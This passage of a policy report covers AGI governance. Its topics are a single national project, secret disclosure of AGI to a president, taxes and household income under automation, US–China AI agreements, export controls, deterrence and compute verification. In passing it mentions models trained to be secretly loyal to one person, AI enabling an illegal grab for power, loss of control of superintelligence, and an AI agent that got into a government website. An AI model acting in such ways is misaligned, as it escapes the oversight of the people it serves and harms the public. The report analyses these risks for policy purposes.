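The effect on the race with China is also uncertain. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large bureaucracy might slow American research. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it even with a long lead.

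Forethought is most concerned about concentrated power. When several companies compete, each employs experts who can examine the others' models and expose wrongdoing, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models widely. The founders of a single project could write similar protections into its rules, but its leaders could drop them later without losing customers to a rival.

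Beall and Forethought both want to protect checks and balances, but disagree about whether nationalisation would help. That depends largely on who would run the project. If the president could dismiss its leaders and keep its work secret from Congress, the project would greatly strengthen the presidency. Independent inspectors and a budget that Congress had to renew each year would reduce that danger. The Anthropic dispute gives some reason for caution, because officials who could have simply changed suppliers tried to cut the company off from much of its business.

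A central project might also lose talent. Foreign researchers could struggle to get security clearance, and others might refuse to work on weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, a competitor. They may be a small minority of staff, but a project that depended on a few hundred leading researchers could not spare many of them.

Some supporters of a single project say that rising costs will force one anyway, so the government should start early and design it well. Forethought replies that there is room for two developers whenever revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If training a model costs $50 billion and the market is worth $120 billion, two companies could each earn $60 billion and cover their own training costs. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a public project trains and tests the basic model, and private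 companies adapt it and compete to sell it. This would keep some competition, though every company would depend on the project for the model.

### A company that tells only the president

Suppose an American company builds AGI four months ahead of its nearest rival, and its chief executive tells only the president. The president would have to judge the claim, as participants did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, and could ask the National Security Agency or the Commerce Department's testing centre to check it. Both are part of the executive branch, so Congress, the courts and the public might still not know about the AGI.

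If several companies were developing AGI, the secret would probably not last, because a rival would have its own AGI four months later. But if the first company's AGI made research ten times faster, the company would make 40 months of progress at the old rate in those four months, and the rival might never catch up. The president could also delay the rival with export controls. In a single government project, more officials would know the secret from the start, but secrecy rules would bind all of them, and there would be no domestic rival to reveal it.

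Anthropic's two restrictions would matter a great deal if a president tried to stay in power illegally. Such a president would normally need thousands of soldiers and analysts to cooperate, but AI that could run weapons and surveillance would reduce the number of people who could refuse. The company supplying the AI could still refuse to allow these uses, as Anthropic did, and Anthropic could defend itself in public and in court. But if the president threatened a company in secret and it gave in, no judge would hear about it.

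Under either arrangement, it would help if someone outside the executive had to be told when an AI company's models passed an agreed threshold. American law already requires presidents to report covert operations to the intelligence committees in Congress or, in exceptional cases, to eight congressional leaders. Congress could require AI companies to notify the same eight people. The company and the president might both ignore that duty, so employees would also need a safe way to report them.

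California's SB 53 provides a weak version of this. It protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires risk summaries, which would give a state office some information that had not passed through the White House, although the company would have written the summaries.

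## Taxes and household income if AI replaces much human work

Most rich states will still rely on people's wages for much of their revenue, whoever controls the AI companies. In the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, social security contributions brought in an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax 23.7%, according to *Revenue Statistics 2025* (OECD, 2025). Value-added tax (VAT) raised 20.5% and corporate income tax 11.9%. Most personal income tax also comes from wages. The OECD (2025) asked 29 countries to split it by type of income, and in nine of them wages supplied more than 80%. In the United States, about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

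AI could reduce the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. Tax revenue might then fall just as more people needed support.

### When growth makes up the loss

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put the average tax rate in the European Union at 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 40% in a country with those rates and a GDP of €1,000 billion. Leaving out consumption taxes, its revenue is

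before: 0.60 × 37.0% + 0.40 × 19.6% = 30.0% of GDP

after: 0.40 × 37.0% + 0.60 × 19.6% = 26.6% of GDP

If GDP stays the same, revenue falls from €300 billion to €266 billion, a loss of about 12%. If GDP doubles, revenue rises to €531 billion. GDP growth of 13% would make up the loss, and AI that replaced so much work would probably bring more.

But spending tends to grow with the economy. A government that still spent 30% of the doubled GDP would need about €600 billion, roughly €70 billion more than it collected. Bastani and colleagues give two reasons why spending is hard to hold down. In their main model, automation raises wages across the economy, which raises costs at schools and hospitals because they employ many people. Richer voters also want more education and health care.

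In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of those in public services, and output grows by 12%. The deficit widens by nearly 1% of output if public services keep up with demand, but shrinks by 1.5% if the government freezes services in real terms. Linking pensions and benefits to prices would also more than close the gap, but pensioners would not share in the growth. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it probably understates the problem.

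Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, rejects the assumption that labour income will decline and advises governments not to change the tax base because of it.

### The evidence on jobs

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated in work that AI tends to automate rather than assist.

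Sceptics point out that the rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic would also have hurt junior programmers. The Stanford team compared workers within the same companies, which answers part of this objection. Other studies found little effect. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists, whose employer has an interest in the answer, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some signs of slower hiring of young people.

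These findings are compatible, because a company can stop recruiting juniors long before it dismisses anyone, and people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. They also pay little tax, so a finance ministry that tracked only revenue would be late to notice a fall in junior hiring. The evidence so far counts against mass displacement by the models of 2023 to 2025, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AGI, which by definition could do most of the jobs that displaced workers might move into.

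### Which tax suits which stage

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the most complete account of how taxes should change. It divides the transition into two stages. In stage 1, AI does more and more of the work, but people still account for most consumption. In stage 2, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. When the paper came out in January 2026, Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which he disclosed in a shorter version, *The future of tax policy*. In March, Anthropic announced that he was joining its economic research staff.

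Raising tax rates on wages would not help for long. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, sets out Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of GDP:

s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from 46% of GDP at a labour share of 60% to less than 10% of GDP at a labour share of 10%.

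For stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes. A 25% tax added to prices takes a fifth of people's spending power, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or existing savings. The owners of AI companies pay it when they spend, and unlike a tax on investment income, it does not penalise saving.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) repeats the usual objection that consumption taxes are regressive. Under a 10% tax on spending, a household that earns $30,000 and spends all of it pays $3,000, or 10% of its income. One that earns $300,000 and spends half pays $15,000, or 5% of its income. If the government sends each household $3,000 from the proceeds, the poorer one pays nothing net and the richer one pays $12,000. A universal payment therefore makes the tax much easier to defend.

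Governments could also tax economic rents, which are profits above what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. If a data centre needed to earn $10 billion a year and earns $30 billion, a tax on the extra $20 billion would not have stopped anyone from building it. But rents are hard to identify. If the same data centre had a one-in-three chance of earning $30 billion a year and otherwise earned nothing, investors expected only $10 billion a year, and the extra $20 billion compensated them for the risk of earning nothing.

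A token tax is a charge on the small pieces of text that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it in stage 1, but only to services sold to final consumers, because taxing business use would discourage companies from adopting productive tools. A tax expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* complains that the unit is difficult to define. A developer could halve its tax bill by redesigning its model so that each token held twice as much text. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price would avoid this problem, and many countries could collect it through their existing VAT.

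Compute taxes fall on chips and data centres. Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve them for stage 2, because taxing compute in stage 1 would discourage investment. They see an early benefit in taxing machines that replace workers, because the tax could steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. That benefit fades once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) instead recommends subsidising AI early on and taxing traditional capital, because in its model AI narrows the pay gap between cognitive workers and others.

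By stage 2 a consumption tax would miss much of the economy, because AI systems would reinvest what they produced. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree. If it takes too much now, there will be less to take later. In their simplest model the best annual tax on AGI capital is

1 − β

where β is the value people place on consumption next year compared with consumption today. With the common estimate of 0.96 the rate is 4%, or $400 billion a year from $10 trillion of capital. Under other plausible assumptions, in which people care more about smooth consumption over time, it rises to about 11%. The model takes for granted that a government could still collect taxes from systems that owned most of the economy, which is at least as doubtful as the rate.

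### Paying households

Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in pay. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 a year received $5,000 a year. Congress let the scheme lapse for new applicants in 2022. Wage insurance encourages people to take a new job quickly, but it does not help people who cannot find one.

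People would receive a universal payment whether or not they found work. At $1,000 a month for each of about 270 million American adults, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly 10% of GDP. That is too much to introduce as a precaution. If AI doubled GDP, the same payment would cost 5% of GDP, which a consumption tax could plausibly cover.

Through a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the returns. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to build such funds before stage 1, because the shares work like insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but workers will still have their wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares should rise in value just as wage taxes fall. A government that waits until then will have to pay much more for them.

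The stages for the taxes and the fund in the table come from Korinek and Lockwood. They do not assign a stage to wage insurance or universal payments, so the placement of those two here depends on whether displaced workers can still find jobs.

| Instrument | When it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Before stage 1 | Share prices can collapse |
| Wage insurance | Early stage 1 | Needs jobs for people to move into |
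| Consumption tax | Stage 1 | Regressive without a payment to households |
| Token tax on final consumers | Stage 1 | Hard to define the unit |
| Tax on rents | Both stages | Hard to tell rents from rewards for risk |
| Universal payment | Late stage 1 onwards | Very expensive until the economy has grown |
| Tax on compute or AGI capital | Stage 2 | Discourages investment if it comes too early |

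### Bills in Congress and offers from companies

American tax law currently favours AI investment. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of this was for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

Several members of Congress proposed to change this in 2026:

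- In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*). A public fund would hold the shares and pay for dividends, housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).
- Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens and spend the money on construction, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
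- Senator Mark Kelly would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*.
- In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres, fewer tax breaks for them, and help for displaced workers (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*).

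Like the AI safety bills, all of these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Kelly's bill also shows how hard they are to draft. The columnist Leahey (2026) points out that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as ten kilobytes of data. A model may need a great deal of computation to write a ten-kilobyte file, but copying that file takes almost none.

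Sanders's office estimates that his fund, which Cameron (2026) criticises in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, would be worth about $7 trillion. But if it paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $820 a year, less than one monthly payment of $1,000. A one-time tax on existing shares is efficient in theory, because it can't discourage investment that has already been made. Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors who had seen it once would expect it again.

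Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. Muresianu argues in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* for reforms that make sense in any scenario, including a shift towards consumption taxes and better unemployment insurance. Governments would be unlikely to regret these measures, and Korinek and Lockwood also want them to strengthen consumption taxes now.

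In April 2026 OpenAI called for higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains and for a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. A company without profits would lose little at first from a higher profits tax, and employers would normally pay the tax on automated labour. OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government a stake of 1% to 5% to start a public wealth fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

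Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 4% annual payout on those shares would give each American about $6 a year. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

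### Profits in one country, lost jobs in another

None of these American proposals would help a country that lost jobs to American AI. Suppose 100,000 people in a poorer country answer calls for American companies and earn $8,000 a year each, or $800 million in total. Their government collects a fifth of that, $160 million, in taxes on their pay and spending. If the American companies switch to an AI service from California, the profit is earned in the United States and the workers' government loses the $160 million. A consumption tax on AI would not replace that revenue, because the service's customers are also American.

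Low-income countries collected 13% of GDP in tax in 2023, compared with 31% in high-income countries, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Low-income countries get more than half of their tax revenue from goods and services, so they depend less directly on taxing wages. But people who lose their wages also buy less, and these governments have little money to support them.

Rich countries without leading AI companies have a milder version of the problem. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax on it in their own countries, the EU deficit in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario widens by 2.9% of output, about three times as much as when Europeans own it. Freezing public services no longer closes the gap. If the tax is instead due where the capital is used, the deficit widens by only 0.8% of output, or 0.2% if governments also freeze public services.

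A government that acts alone to tax foreign technology companies risks retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The same month, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the 15% global minimum tax on multinationals.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on that minimum with higher rates for the most profitable companies, which would make moving profits to tax havens less rewarding. By itself, the tax would send most of the money to the countries where AI companies have their headquarters or book their profits. The country that lost its call centres would gain only if governments also agreed to share the revenue, and earlier talks on giving customers' countries a larger share have stalled.

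## Agreements between countries

A government that slows its own AI companies for safety risks falling behind, just as one that acts alone in taxing foreign technology companies risks retaliation. Both risks would be smaller if other countries adopted the same policy, but each government has to worry that the others will promise to do so and then break their word.

### Why two countries might race

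Suppose countries A and B can each restrain their AI developers or race to build superintelligence. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both cut corners on safety and may lose control of what they build. But A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

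The result changes if racing alone is worth less, say 2 instead of 5, because the rival can soon copy the work or defend against it. A would now rather restrain if it expects B to do so, though it may still race for fear that B will. If A thinks B will restrain with probability r, restraint is worth 3r to A and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. A should restrain only if r is above 50%, so even a promise could help if it made A more confident that B will restrain.

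Verification can work even when the prize is 5. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if q is above 50%. With a prize of 9, q would have to be above 75%, and with a prize of 101, above 98%. A leader who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently will therefore want almost perfect inspections, while one who expects the winner to be only a few months ahead could accept much less reliable ones.

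The numbers are invented, and real leaders may disagree about them. An official who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control may see little harm in a race, and therefore little reason to sign an agreement. Shared evidence about the dangers could change that official's mind, which is the best argument for international bodies that only study AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

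During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences about this from their written statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text refers to AI throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

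The incident channel would be most useful if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's computers by accident. If a runaway Chinese program were attacking American hospitals, a quick warning from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an act of war. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

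The 1963 agreement on the hotline between Washington and Moscow was much more specific, down to the route of the cable and the teleprinters at each end. But a hotline only helps if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit may help with this, because the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

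In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a wider purpose for the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would cost little, and each side would learn what the other considers dangerous. Tests for weapons skills, which the testing institutes already keep secret, would be harder to share.

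Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two sides described the results differently. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, a term he did not define, and had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but does not present this as a joint commitment.

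Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean anything from an officer approving every target to a general having approved the software a year earlier.

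In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts. The Shenzhen talks are still a change from September, when Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Declarations and scientific reports

Britain wants a broader agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use the year to broker a deal, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. His proposed Manchester Compact has four parts, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

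- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The compact could turn openness and outside checks into precise duties, with deadlines and named inspectors. Human control is harder to promise, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for a system far more capable than its operators. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards should show how specific the compact could be.

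G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus. In 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, but the other leaders adopted a declaration anyway. They could also adopt an AI compact without the United States, but it would have little effect because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members.

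The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers similar topics but concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks. It summarises the research without recommending policies. The international network of AI safety institutes does more practical work, running joint tests and comparing methods. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China.

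| Arrangement | Status | Does it bind, inform or declare? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in writing | Informs |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in writing, details unclear | Would inform |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Described by Bessent | Declares |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Would probably only declare |
| UN scientific panel | Established | Informs |
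| UN global dialogue | Established | Informs, through discussion |
| International AI Safety Report | Published since 2025 | Informs |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Operating since 2024 | Informs |

None of these arrangements would stop a country from building superintelligence. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence.

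### Export controls

Unlike agreements, export controls allow a government to use its own law to restrain another country without its consent. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The limits have changed several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them. It kept stricter rules for more powerful chips.

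The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions are among the threats to the improvement in relations.

Supporters of export controls on chips argue that the controls preserve an American lead, which the United States could use to work on safety. They say the controls also give the United States something to offer, such as chips in return for inspections. Critics answer that the controls encourage smuggling and give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will lose both its leverage and an easy way to count China's chips, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

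China has begun to build a similar system. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not providing access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore serve a Malaysian bank from computers in China without a licence, but might need one to install the same model in Kuala Lumpur.

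The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). For countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models, the main uncertainty is how easily developers will get permission to publish the next ones.

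### Sabotage, resilience or delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could then disarm it. The threatened country would sabotage the rival's project before that happened, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and perhaps bombing data centres if those failed. In their view, if every country expects this, none will make an all-out bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

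Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent largely exists already, since data centres are hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by telling rivals what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting each other see enough to avoid mistakes.

One important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a country has to attack first, based on its own judgement of a rival's research. That judgement could easily be wrong. Participants in RAND's exercise could not tell whether an American company had built AGI, and a secret laboratory in China would be harder to assess. A country that expected sabotage might also hide its chips or spread them across many sites.

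Sabotage may not achieve much either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Bombing a data centre would probably cause a longer delay, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. MAIM could still discourage an open race, but depending on it in a crisis would be dangerous.

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) propose a more defensive approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival with better AI would have less to gain from attacking. They accept that a race could be disastrous if each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, but their strategy isn't meant to win the race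 or slow it down.

Rideout draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines, which meant that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. In the two-country example, Rideout shrinks the prize for racing alone from 5 towards 2. It is close to a no-regret measure because it needs no treaty or trust in Beijing, and most of the work would be useful even if AGI took decades.

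This approach may fail in the case that frightens people most. If the first country to automate AI research makes years of progress in a few months, its rival's defences could be obsolete before they are ready. Defences against foreign weapons also don't stop a country from losing control of its own AI. And China might not believe that new American countermeasures were purely defensive.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. This scenario, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast.

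Under Plan A, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. That makes it much harder for anyone to pull ahead in secret, and governments can see when a new method requires tighter limits. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapses. This threat is like MAIM's, but it backs up an agreement that both sides have accepted.

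AI Futures argues that continuing the AI race would end in human extinction or in a tiny group controlling the world's only superintelligences. Readers who share that fear will consider an 11-year delay a small sacrifice. Others will point out that each year of delay also postpones new medicines and other benefits, and that publishing all research would give American discoveries to China, terrorists and any covert project.

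The deal in Plan A, set in 2029, could also come too late. Two of the plan's creators, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, also worked on a forecast whose current estimate is that AI will outdo the best human research team in 2027. If that is right, the deal would come two years afterward. The scenario needs a concrete date, though, and its creators say they want something like the plan soon.

### How inspectors would check

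An agreement to delay superhuman AI depends on inspections, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after ratifying it.

Few factories can make the best AI chips, so an AI treaty could require manufacturers to record each chip and owners to declare where it is. Governments can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres, which need large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would use roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city.

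Inspectors would then have to learn what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip regularly saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint identifies the model without revealing it.
2. The developer gives the inspector a record of the training run, including the data and several saved versions of the model.
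3. The inspector repeats short, randomly chosen parts of the run and checks that the results match the record and the fingerprints.

The inspector needs to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a country secretly uses 10,000 of its million declared chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

That looks good enough for most of the payoffs in the two-country example, but the calculation assumes that every chip is declared and every check works. Random checks of declared chips cannot find a hidden data centre. Countries would also need a trusted place to repeat the training, because they would not want a rival's officials to see their data or models.

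Hidden sites become more dangerous over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. Those chips would use less than 6 megawatts, which a factory could draw without attracting attention. An 11-year delay would therefore need repeatedly tightened limits, as well as informants, spies and protection for whistleblowers.

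Automated AI research is even harder to police. The AI agents doing it run on the same chips as models that serve customers, and the two look much alike from outside the building. Inspectors would probably need to see summaries of what the agents were working on. A treaty could make their job easier by allowing large-scale automated research only at a few monitored sites.

Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle to international agreements on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026.

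### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but some control things that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. These countries could make sales conditional on inspections. They would have to act together and would probably need American approval, because the United States also supplies important parts and software.

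Negele and colleagues find that Europe as a whole has only limited leverage over the AI supply chain. They want their proposed preparedness report to examine how Europe could strengthen international stability as well as its own economy. Providing inspectors could be a first step, since the United States and China might both accept Swiss or Singaporean experts more readily than each other's. Those experts would first need experience with frontier models. Britain has offered to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, which could help train these experts.

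Smaller countries also need warnings about AI incidents. Australia has no part in the US–China channel, so it would not have been warned through it about the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said the United States intends to work closely with allies on superintelligence, according to IANS. Sending incident alerts to more countries would be a simple way to start.

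Access to the technology could be a larger gain. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is already courting other countries with open-source AI. Competition between the United States and China gives a country without its own models some bargaining power, because it can ask each side for computing power, training or guaranteed service. In return, it might promise not to host unmonitored data centres.

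The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, so countries asked to give up frontier AI would have good reason to demand fixed dates and guaranteed access.
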